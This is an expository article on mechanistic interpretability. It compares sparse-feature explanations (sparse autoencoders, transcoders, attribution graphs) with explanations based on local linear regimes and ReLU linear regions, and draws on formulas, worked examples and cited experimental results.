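# Sparse features or local linear regimes: two explanations of what neural networks compute

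## What the two explanations say

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Engineers design a network and a training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and researchers then try to describe what those numbers compute. Most current work on language models explains a computation as a few active features from a very large set, where each feature is a fixed direction in the network's internal space. A rival explanation is that each input falls into one of many regimes, and within a regime the network applies one full linear map. Both explanations start from the same arithmetic, and for a single simple layer they are two ways of writing the same matrix.

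### Activations, layers and linear maps

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given layer is called its *activation* at that layer. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Moving in one direction in this space means changing the numbers together in fixed proportions.

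In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the activation. It adds to it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Attention moves information between tokens. The *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) works on each token separately, and most of the argument about features and regimes concerns the MLP.

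An MLP multiplies the activation by a matrix, W_in, to get a longer list with one number for each neuron, or "hidden unit". It applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, then multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_out, to get back to the original length. The original transformer uses the nonlinear function ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

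Multiplying by a matrix is a *linear map*. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so doubling the input doubles the output. Two linear maps in a row make another linear map, so an MLP without the ReLU would be equivalent to a single matrix. The *rank* of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-one map computes a single weighted sum of its input and outputs one fixed direction scaled by that sum.

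For a nonlinear function, the closest equivalent to a linear function's matrix is the *Jacobian*, which gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly from a particular starting point. The Jacobian usually differs from input to input. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains that the Jacobian's null space contains the input directions that a network discards near a given input, and that the Jacobian's *rank* is the number of dimensions in which the output can change there.

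A *gate* is a quantity, computed from the input, that determines whether and how strongly part of a layer contributes. In the simplest case, ReLU, a unit is on if its number is positive and off otherwise.

### One formula, read two ways

Leave out the constants that some networks add at each step. A ReLU layer then computes

y = W_out · relu(W_in · x)

Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, set out the standard derivation of what happens next. ReLU either leaves a number alone or sets it to zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or by 0. Put those ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D(x), with zeros everywhere else, and the layer becomes

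y = W_out · D(x) · W_in · x

At the input x, the layer acts as the matrix W_out · D(x) · W_in. D(x) is the same for all inputs that share one on/off pattern, so the layer is exactly linear across that set, and inside the set the matrix is also the Jacobian. With the constants restored, the map in each such region is a linear map plus a constant.

In the feature reading, multiplying out the product gives the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each active unit. Each piece is built from the unit's row of W_in (the direction the unit measures) and its column of W_out (the direction it adds). Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, suggests regarding this sum as a natural standard form of a layer's parameters, because some changes to the raw weights, such as reordering the neurons, leave the layer's behaviour the same. Explaining the layer then means describing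 what each active piece detects and what it adds. A model's own neurons rarely have a clean meaning, so in practice researchers train a transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute for the layer, and interpret its units.

The regime explanation treats the network's linear map as a whole and groups the inputs that share it. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) states this view explicitly. Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a cell of the input space, and within each cell the network is one linear map plus a constant. The exact cells are useless as an explanation because a deep network can have so many that some contain a single input. *REALM* therefore trains a shallower network to imitate the deep one, groups its cells by the similarity of their on/off patterns, and fits one linear model to each group. A regime in this sense is nearly always an approximation, a set of cells whose maps are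 similar enough to treat as one.

The two explanations agree for one input and one layer. They differ on whether small pieces recur across inputs in many different combinations, or whole maps recur.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two hidden units that computes

y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction for the absolute value of a single number. In the two-input example here, W_in has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W_out is (1, 1). With the input (5, 2), the hidden units receive 3 and −3, so only the first is on.

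| Input | Unit on | W_out · D(x) · W_in | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2), or any x1 > x2 | first | (1, −1) | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| (2, 5), or any x1 < x2 | second | (−1, 1) | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| (4, 4), or any x1 = x2 | neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the feature explanation, the layer has two features, "x1 is larger, by this much" and "x2 is larger, by this much", and it adds up whichever is active. In the regime explanation, the layer subtracts x2 from x1 where x1 is larger, and x1 from x2 where x2 is larger. The ties in the last row are the boundary between these two regimes. The two explanations are the same because the two units are never active together, so the map in each regime is exactly what one unit contributes.

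The two explanations stop agreeing when the layer computes several of these differences at once. If it computes ten, each from its own pair of inputs, it has 20 units. Each difference has two possible on/off patterns, apart from ties, so the layer has 2^10 = 1,024 regimes. An explanation that lists 20 features is therefore much shorter than one that lists 1,024 maps.

It is just as easy to construct an example that favors local linear regimes. A layer might rotate a 1,000-number activation one way when the text is English and another way when it is Spanish. Two linear maps describe this layer completely. A sum of rank-one pieces needs at least 1,000 of them active on every input to match either rotation, so it is not sparse. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) makes the general point that K active units confine the output to K dimensions, while K active linear maps can each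 have full rank. Which explanation is shorter therefore depends on what the layer does, and a toy example cannot show which is shorter for a language model.

### Gates that are not simply on or off

Many current models use smoother gates instead of ReLU. Meta's Llama 3, for instance, uses SwiGLU, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. One list is Z · x, a linear function of the input x for some matrix Z, and the other holds the gates. The formula still holds as W_out · G(x) · Z, but the diagonal of G(x) contains graded values instead of ones and zeros.

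A model with graded values does not have these regions, because two different inputs will almost never produce exactly the same values. A regime in such a model has to be a group of inputs with *similar* maps, and someone has to decide how similar the maps must be.

In a model with graded gates, "the linear map at this input" can mean either of two matrices, and anyone making a claim about regimes should specify which one they mean. The first comes from freezing the gates. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze every gate at its value for one input, along with the normalisation and attention weights, in several open models including Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The resulting linear system reproduced the real model's output with a relative error of about one part in a million, but only at that exact input. The second matrix is the ordinary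 Jacobian, which also includes how the gates change as the input changes. It did not reproduce the output when Golden multiplied it by the input. In the ReLU layer above, the two matrices are the same.

### Representation and computation

The formula describes how a layer turns one activation into the next. How an activation represents information is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. Both explanations have a version for each question.

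| | How information is represented | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | An activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock | A layer's output is a sum of a few rank-one pieces |
| Regimes | Activations form local clouds, each with its own centre and directions of variation | A layer applies a full linear map that depends on the input |

The top left cell is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list nonlinear counterexamples. The hypothesis goes together with the idea of superposition, which is that a model stores more features than its activation has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

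Evidence about how activations are arranged is not evidence about how layers compute with them. A layer whose units are all on for every input applies the same linear map to every input, even if its activations form distinct clouds, so finding clouds does not show that the layer switches maps. Similarly, finding interpretable directions in an activation does not show how the next layer uses them. Elhage and colleagues stress that "linear" in this context describes only the step from features to activations, and that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

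Olah, who works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, admits he underrated this distinction. Researchers began with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few directions, and moved on to transcoders, which imitate a layer. Olah argues that an odd choice of directions for describing an activation does little harm, because the description is still valid. An imitation of a layer can do more harm, because it can give the right outputs by a different mechanism and then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

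The two explanations can also be combined. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace an MLP with gated linear maps that are purely units of computation. They intend the maps to be studied together with sparse features, which describe the maps' inputs and outputs. Someone could accept sparse features as an account of representation and still prefer local linear regimes as an account of computation.

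### What counts as a feature

Researchers disagree about what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. The second, "a property that humans can understand", excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards the third, "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", but conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues accept any geometric structure in activation space, including a curved one, that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any subspace and use experiments to determine whether it means anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025)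 points out a more basic confusion, in which some people use the word for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and others use it for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The two explanations don't conflict under the looser definitions of a feature. The subspace that a regime's map can reach is a feature by Joshi and colleagues' definition, and "this text is in Spanish" is a feature of the input even if it only selects a map. The explanations compete only if a sparse feature is defined more narrowly, as a fixed direction that is active on few inputs and stands for one concept or one computation.

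### What would make one explanation better

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two published accounts of one algorithmic task that contradicted each other, though both looked valid for the same model. The field had no agreed way to choose between them. There are at least four standards for choosing between features and regimes, and the choice can depend on which standard is used.

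A better explanation could be a *shorter* one, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation posits from the amount of information needed to write it down. On activations of 1,000 numbers, a full linear map takes a million numbers to specify, while the rank-one piece for one feature takes 2,000. Two maps therefore take as many numbers to write down as a thousand features, not counting the gates, even though two maps sound far simpler.

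One explanation could be more *faithful* than the other, meaning that it uses the same mechanism as the network rather than only matching its outputs. Olah ranks faithfulness above simplicity, arguing that a clumsy but faithful explanation only makes understanding the network more work.

One explanation could be more *stable* than the other, meaning that fitting it twice gives the same answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that, for one type of sparse autoencoder, the agreement between features from separate training runs is about 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Some researchers reply that features are just a convenient way of dividing things up and need not be unique. Regimes can be unstable in another way. In an idealised analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that using more regimes can improve the approximation, but may also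 make it easier for a small change to an input to move it into a different regime.

The sparse-feature explanation could also be *easier to understand*. A person can often guess what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it. To understand a regime, they have to work out which inputs belong to it and what its map does to them, which is hard to do from a table of a million numbers.

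The two explanations differ on four points. The first is whether regimes combine. If several maps can be active on the same input and add together, a regime begins to resemble a feature of higher rank. The second is whether anyone can recover the regimes, or the features, from data. Joshi and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that a sparse set of directions with a low reconstruction error is the only such set. The third is whether a person can understand a regime once a method has found it. The fourth is whether regimes or features match the mechanism by which the network gets from one activation to the next.

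## The case for sparse features

Supporters of sparse features point out that a language model has to represent a huge number of concepts, but any one passage involves only a few of them. A soup recipe involves cooking and quantities, but not volcanoes or contract law. If a model gave every concept its own dimension, an activation of 4,000 numbers could hold only 4,000 concepts, which seems far too few. Superposition allows more by representing concepts as slightly overlapping directions, which interfere little with each other as long as most concepts are absent at any moment.

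On the sparse-features view, the same features should recur in new combinations across very different inputs. A finite list of features could therefore account for a model's behaviour on new text.

### How many features a model can store

Suppose there are m features with directions a_1 to a_m, and z_i is the strength of feature i in some text. The activation is

x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m

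with nearly all the strengths at zero. Before the next layer can use feature i, it has to recover z_i from x. The simplest way is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with a list of weights b_i:

b_i · x = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum, over every other feature j, of z_j (b_i · a_j)

The layer wants the first term. The rest is interference from other features.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. *Linear accessibility* means each feature's value can also be recovered as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Garg et al. ask how many dimensions, d, a layer needs for both to hold when at most k features are active and every recovered value must be accurate to within ε.

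A rough version of their argument for the upper limit goes as follows. If every unwanted product b_i · a_j is smaller than ε/k, then k active features with strengths of at most 1 can add up to an error of at most ε. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is about √(log m / d). Making this smaller than ε/k requires

d ≈ k² log m / ε²

The number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Doubling the number of active features, k, takes about four times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues also prove a lower limit of roughly (k² / log k) · log(m/k) dimensions for a linear readout, so no choice of directions can do much better. Adding a threshold to the readout, as a ReLU unit does, hardly helps. A nonlinear decoding procedure needs far fewer dimensions, about k log(m/k).

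The theorem shows that superposition is possible, but not whether trained models use it. It is also a worst-case result, covering every possible combination of k features. A real layer may need fewer dimensions, because it only has to handle the combinations that occur in text and because interference of opposite signs partly cancels.

### Finding the features

The usual way to look for these directions is to train a sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model of the time. Each feature i has an encoder direction e_i, which detects it, and a decoder direction d_i, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation:

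f_i(x) = relu(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

Here b_i and c are learned constants and F is the size of the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (the sum over i of f_i(x) ‖d_i‖)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the decoder direction, the SAE could lower the second penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate.

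Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and turning a feature up changed the model's output in ways that matched the feature's apparent meaning.

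These results showed that the method could work outside very small models, which had been in doubt. But as much as 35% of the variance remained unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations.

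Researchers have since built dictionaries for many open models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a set from Alibaba and promise to release the weights. The set covers every layer of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 at three places (the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output), plus the early layers of the 8-billion version. These SAEs use a different gate, JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and their training directly penalises the number of active features.

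He and colleagues measured both the variance explained and how much the model's predictions worsened when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the number of active features from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the predictions. Details that account for very little of the variance can evidently affect the model's predictions, so a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found everything important.

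### From features to computations

A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and tries to produce the MLP's output:

ŷ = c + the sum over i of relu(e_i · x + b_i) d_i

Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where ŷ is the transcoder's output. Each feature is a gated rank-one piece of the transcoder's map from x to ŷ, but the MLP may not compute its own output from the same pieces.

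An *attribution graph* links these features across layers for one particular prompt. The researchers first hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on that prompt. What earlier features wrote then travels to later layers through a fixed linear map, M. The contribution of an earlier feature s to the input of a later feature t is

f_s · (e_t · M d_s)

that is, how active s is, multiplied by how well its output, once carried forward, matches what t detects. Adding up these contributions, along with those from the token embeddings, the learned constants and the transcoders' errors, gives the whole input to t. The researchers then discard the weak links and group similar features by hand.

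Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used such a graph in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. They built it from a related kind of dictionary that has 10 million features and spans several layers. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take it to 51. In the graph, features for the previous line's width and the current position activate features for the number of characters left. Those combine with features for the planned next word to activate features that predict a line break. Nobody had set up the method to look for a character count, and this kind of discovery is the best practical argument for sparse features.

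The graph relies on a local linear description, because M is fixed only for that prompt. But supporters of sparse features add that the pieces M joins have meanings that carry over to other prompts.

### The tangent-space test

Most evidence for sparse features comes from training a dictionary and checking whether its entries make sense. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) derived a geometric prediction that they could test without finding the features first.

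Activations occupy only a subset of the space available to them. The *tangent space* at a point contains the directions in which an activation can move slightly while staying in that subset. At a point on a circle, for example, it is the direction of the line that just touches the circle there. If an activation is a sum of a few features, making one of them slightly stronger or weaker moves the activation along that feature's direction, so the directions of the active features span the tangent space. Since the activation is itself a weighted sum of those directions, it must lie in its tangent space.

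On a circle centred on the origin, by contrast, the arrow from the centre to any point is at right angles to the tangent there, so none of it lies in the tangent space. Mackey and colleagues split each activation into a tangent part and a *normal* part at right angles to it. The tangent part should contain mostly what the model stores as sparse sums, and the normal part mostly what it stores on curves.

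The separation is only approximate, and a positive result doesn't establish that a model uses sparse sums, because anything else the model can freely scale up and down also passes the test. Suppose a model stores the day of the week on a circle, and makes the circle larger when the day is more relevant. An activation can then move straight outwards along its own direction, so it lies in its own tangent space even though the concept is curved. Gurnee and colleagues describe their curved features as having this kind of adjustable magnitude.

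Mackey and colleagues first checked the method on a small network with 16-dimensional activations. The network had to add numbers modulo 53 (where the count returns to 0 after 52) and, at the same time, rebuild a list of eight numbers of which only two were nonzero. Networks usually do modular addition by placing numbers on circles, and this one used two circles, which took up four dimensions. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the rebuilding task almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged the rebuilding. The result was clean, but the case was easy because the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart and its circles were almost perfect.

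In language models nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Mackey and colleagues used the *Jacobian lens*, a readout that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. It multiplies an activation by the average Jacobian from that layer to a late one, then converts the result into a ranking of tokens. They tested how highly the lens ranks a token that the model should be using internally, such as an intermediate result in a sum or a rhyme it will need later, with rank 1 being best. They estimated the tangent space by taking the main directions of variation among similar token embeddings and carrying them forward to the layer in question with the network's Jacobians.

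In Qwen-2.5 7B, keeping only the tangent part improved results on five of the six task sets and left the sixth, poetry, unchanged. The share of items with a correct token in the top ten rose from 41% to 55%, while with the normal part alone it was 1%. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the tangent part did about as well as the whole activation. The result for OLMo-2 7B is less clear. Its average rank improved, but mainly because of very large numbers on one task set, and its top-ten share fell from 51% to 42%.

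Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo, the median rank of the intermediate result worsened from 7 to 26 with the tangent part and improved to 3 with the normal part. In LLaMA, it worsened from 7 to 17 with the tangent part and to 16 with the normal part, so both parts seem necessary. Curved representations of numbers would produce this pattern. In Qwen, though, the tangent part improved the rank from 35 to 6. The arithmetic set has only 25 held-out problems, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

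Mackey and colleagues also replaced the averaged Jacobian with the exact one for each input. This comparison matters to the rival explanation because the exact Jacobian is the local linear map at that input. Each rank below is the average of the medians for the six task sets. The last column measures how far the readout's predictions are from the model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Lower values are better throughout.

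| Model | Jacobian | Rank, whole activation | Rank, tangent part | Rank, normal part | Distance from real output, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | averaged | 461.8 | 137.0 | 9,609.4 | 10.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | exact local | 466.2 | 616.2 | 2,970.4 | 6.76 |
| OLMo-2 7B | averaged | 251.3 | 169.5 | 528.1 | 7.30 |
| OLMo-2 7B | exact local | 460.9 | 590.1 | 871.0 | 4.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | averaged | 23.9 | 19.4 | 278.5 | 4.72 |
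| LLaMA-3.2 3B | exact local | 187.3 | 369.0 | 572.3 | 3.33 |

The exact local map came closer to the real output than the averaged map in all three models. It was also better at finding intermediate results in arithmetic, with median ranks of 1, 1 and 3 against 35, 7 and 7. Across all tasks, however, the averaged map did much better in OLMo and LLaMA, and about equally well in Qwen. The averaged map, which is the same for every input, thus seems good at revealing which concepts are present, which fits the idea of fixed directions, while the local map seems better at predicting what the model will do next.

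Mackey and colleagues suggest that the exact Jacobian picks up noise from the particular context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found something similar when they grouped activations into clusters and fitted a Jacobian to each. Their readout improved mostly because they could discard the clusters with poor Jacobians. They then merged the rest into a single map.

Two details weaken the table's support for sparse features. The tangent part outperforms the whole activation only with the averaged map. When Mackey and colleagues restricted each Jacobian to the tangent space before averaging, performance fell sharply because the restricted Jacobians largely cancelled one another in later layers. The test supports the claim that sparse sums are a large part of what these models store, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim that nothing else matters.

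### Split features and lookup tables

Critics often object that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a feature may *split* into several narrower ones, so that "mathematics" becomes features such as "algebra" and "geometry". A narrow feature can also *absorb* part of a general one. If a feature for "dog" already includes the direction for "animal", the SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by leaving the "animal" feature off whenever a dog appears. Anyone using the "animal" feature to detect animals would then miss dogs. He et al. suspect both problems in their own SAEs, where a dictionary of 65,000 features recovered the model's behaviour from attention outputs less reliably than one of 16,000.

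Splitting is easier to defend than absorption, which makes a feature's apparent meaning wrong. Coarse and fine features can both be accurate, just as maps of a country and a city can, and Templeton and colleagues found a regular relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to give that concept its own feature. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, which rewards the SAE for using fewer features even where the model uses more.

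A related worry is that sparse features may make addition look like a lookup table when the network is using a simpler rule. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found features that work like entries in a lookup table. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. A full table for the last digit has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. In Mackey and colleagues' small network, addition took place on two circles in four dimensions, but an SAE used 22 of its 28 features to cover those circles piece by piece.

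Networks sometimes split a computation into local pieces. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds their representations together, each along its own direction. Neurons in the next MLP compare the numbers only within limited ranges, so a list of local detectors is a fair description of them. Neurons one layer later combine these partial comparisons into a single answer.

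The study also qualifies the arithmetic exceptions. The numbers in Qwen lie on a curve, but changing the activation along a single straight direction was enough to change the model's answer. This fits Mackey and colleagues' finding that the tangent part was enough for arithmetic in Qwen. Hindupur and colleagues show only that these directions are sufficient, and the model may have other ways of reaching the answer. They also limit the claim to quantities that run along a line, which excludes cycles such as the days of the week.

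### Hierarchies, curves and blocks

Some concepts have a structure that a flat list of directions misses. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) considers trees of concepts, such as animals divided into dogs and cats. It assumes that directions at different levels are at right angles, while directions at the same level may overlap. Standard SAEs failed to recover this pattern from artificial data, but the paper's alternative recovered both levels. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

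This repair changes how the SAE finds features but keeps the idea that an activation is a sum of them. It gives up linear accessibility, because later choices depend on earlier ones. Garg and colleagues' result suggests that a model could store more this way, though what it stores would be harder for the next layer to use.

Concepts represented along curves are a more serious problem. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count on a twisting curve. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among those averages. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, and usually two are active at once. Interpolating between neighbouring features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as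 two descriptions of the same object, but they say that breaking a curve into features imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) identify two ways an SAE can represent such a curve. It can *capture* the curve with a small group of features that are active together everywhere on it and span the space it lies in, or *tile* the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. They find that in practice SAEs mostly mix the two, spreading the curve over many redundant features, which they call *dilution*.

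They argue that this explains several earlier disappointments with SAEs. Steering with one feature often fails because it pushes the activation off the curve. Two training runs can produce different features because there are many ways to tile the same curve. And a feature that covers part of a curve may look meaningless by itself. For existing dictionaries, they propose searching for groups of features that tend to activate together or exclude one another, and interpreting each group as a unit.

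A more thorough repair is to build the groups into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each direction with a block of b directions:

x ≈ the sum over active blocks g of z_g D_g

D_g holds the block's directions and z_g holds its b coordinates. Sparsity limits how many blocks are active, but the coordinates within an active block can take any values. The size of z_g measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction gives the position within the concept, such as the day of the week.

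On artificial data made by adding points from several curves and surfaces, the block dictionaries recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each component. A standard SAE recovered 53%, and a mixture of factor analyzers, which assigns each activation to one cloud, recovered 38%. The data were built as sums, so this shows that block dictionaries work when their assumptions hold.

Stronger evidence comes from a real network, the vision model DINOv3. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including the bits that identify the active features. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89 bits, whereas identifying 32 separate directions out of 32,768 takes about 362. Storing the coordinates takes additional bits, but the total was still lower for blocks than for single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried.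 The best block size was between two and four dimensions. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

In a block dictionary, a concept need not be a single direction, but an activation is still a sum of a few reusable parts. Those reusable parts distinguish sparse features from an explanation with one regime per input. The numbers so far come from vision models, and language models may need blocks of a different size.

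### Where the programme stands

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Anthropic's team, which did much of the work described here, made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

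Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with any rival account of neural networks. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Recent cases of unwanted behaviour have also created a need for investigators who can examine a model's internals. Researchers still use sparse dictionaries for narrower purposes. In *Circuits Updates* in June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

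## The case from the network's own linear regions

A ReLU network's weights determine its linear regions, whereas the features in a sparse dictionary depend on the dictionary size and sparsity penalty that researchers choose when they train it. Anyone with the network's weights can find the region an input falls in and compute the exact linear map the network applies there. An explanation based on regions would therefore describe the network itself, without relying on a second model. But a network has far too many regions to explain one at a time, and most current language models have no exact linear regions.

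### How regions form

The formula for a single ReLU layer extends to a whole network. Leaving out constants again, a network with two hidden layers computes

y = W_3 · D_2(x) · W_2 · D_1(x) · W_1 · x

where D_1(x) and D_2(x) hold the ones and zeros for each layer. As long as the on/off pattern stays the same, everything in front of x is one fixed matrix, however many layers there are.

A unit in the first layer switches on or off where its weighted sum crosses zero. With two inputs this boundary is a straight line, and with more inputs it is a flat surface. The first-layer boundaries cut the input space into flat-sided pieces called *polytopes*. Units in later layers cut these pieces further. Their boundaries bend where they meet an earlier unit's boundary, because the later unit's sum is a different linear function of the input on each side.

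A network with one input and four units is enough to show how depth adds regions. The first layer computes relu(x) and relu(−x), which add up to |x|. The second computes relu(|x| − 1) and relu(1 − |x|), which add up to the distance between |x| and 1.

| Input | First-layer unit on | Second-layer unit on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | relu(−x) | relu(\|x\| − 1) | −x − 1 |
| −1 < x < 0 | relu(−x) | relu(1 − \|x\|) | x + 1 |
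| 0 < x < 1 | relu(x) | relu(1 − \|x\|) | 1 − x |
| x > 1 | relu(x) | relu(\|x\| − 1) | x − 1 |

Each second-layer unit switches at both −1 and 1 because the first layer folds the line in half. Another layer of two units could fold it again, producing eight regions from six units in total.

When an input crosses one boundary, one unit switches on or off, which changes a single diagonal entry of D_1 or D_2. The overall matrix then changes by a rank-one piece, made from what that unit detects and what it adds. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar maps, and the differences between regions consist of the same pieces that the feature explanation uses.

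Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk developed a general theory of these networks in 2018, based on *splines*, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. The theory uses the fact that relu(z) is the larger of two linear functions, 0 and z. For one layer whose units have weights w_i and constants b_i,

the sum over i of relu(w_i · x + b_i) = the largest value of μ · x + c over all on/off patterns

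Here μ is the sum of the weights w_i of the units that are on, and c is the sum of their constants. At x, the layer uses the pattern with the largest value.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule based on distance. Each region has a *centroid*, μ, and a number, r, and x belongs to the region for which ‖x − μ‖² − r is smallest. For the single layer above, r = ‖μ‖² + 2c. Some clustering methods similarly assign each point to its nearest centre, but this rule favours regions with larger r, so a centroid can lie outside its own region. In a deep network, each layer subdivides the regions from the layer before.

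All of this is exact for ReLU but only approximate for the smoother gates described earlier. Even a transformer with ReLU MLPs has no regions in which the whole model is exactly linear, because the weights attention gives to different tokens change continuously with the input.

### How many regions a network has

Repeated folding can make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the example of a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, which a network can compute with only 3n + 4 units. But when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights, most of the structure disappeared.

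They proved that ordinary networks are far simpler, at least before training. In a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, regardless of depth. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The number of regions along a line dipped early in training and rose again, but stayed close to the number of units.

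In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) extended the result to inputs with more dimensions. They count *activation regions*, in which the on/off pattern is constant. There are always at least as many of these as linear regions, since two patterns occasionally give the same map. For a network with N units and n inputs, the average number per unit of volume is at most

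(T · N)^n / n! if N is at least n, and 2^N if N is smaller

The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how widely their biases vary. The theorem covers trained networks only if T stays moderate during training, which Hanin and Rolnick tested by experiment. On two-dimensional slices through the MNIST input space, the number of regions started near N²/2 and changed little, and networks trained to memorise random data behaved similarly. A survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of these experiments.

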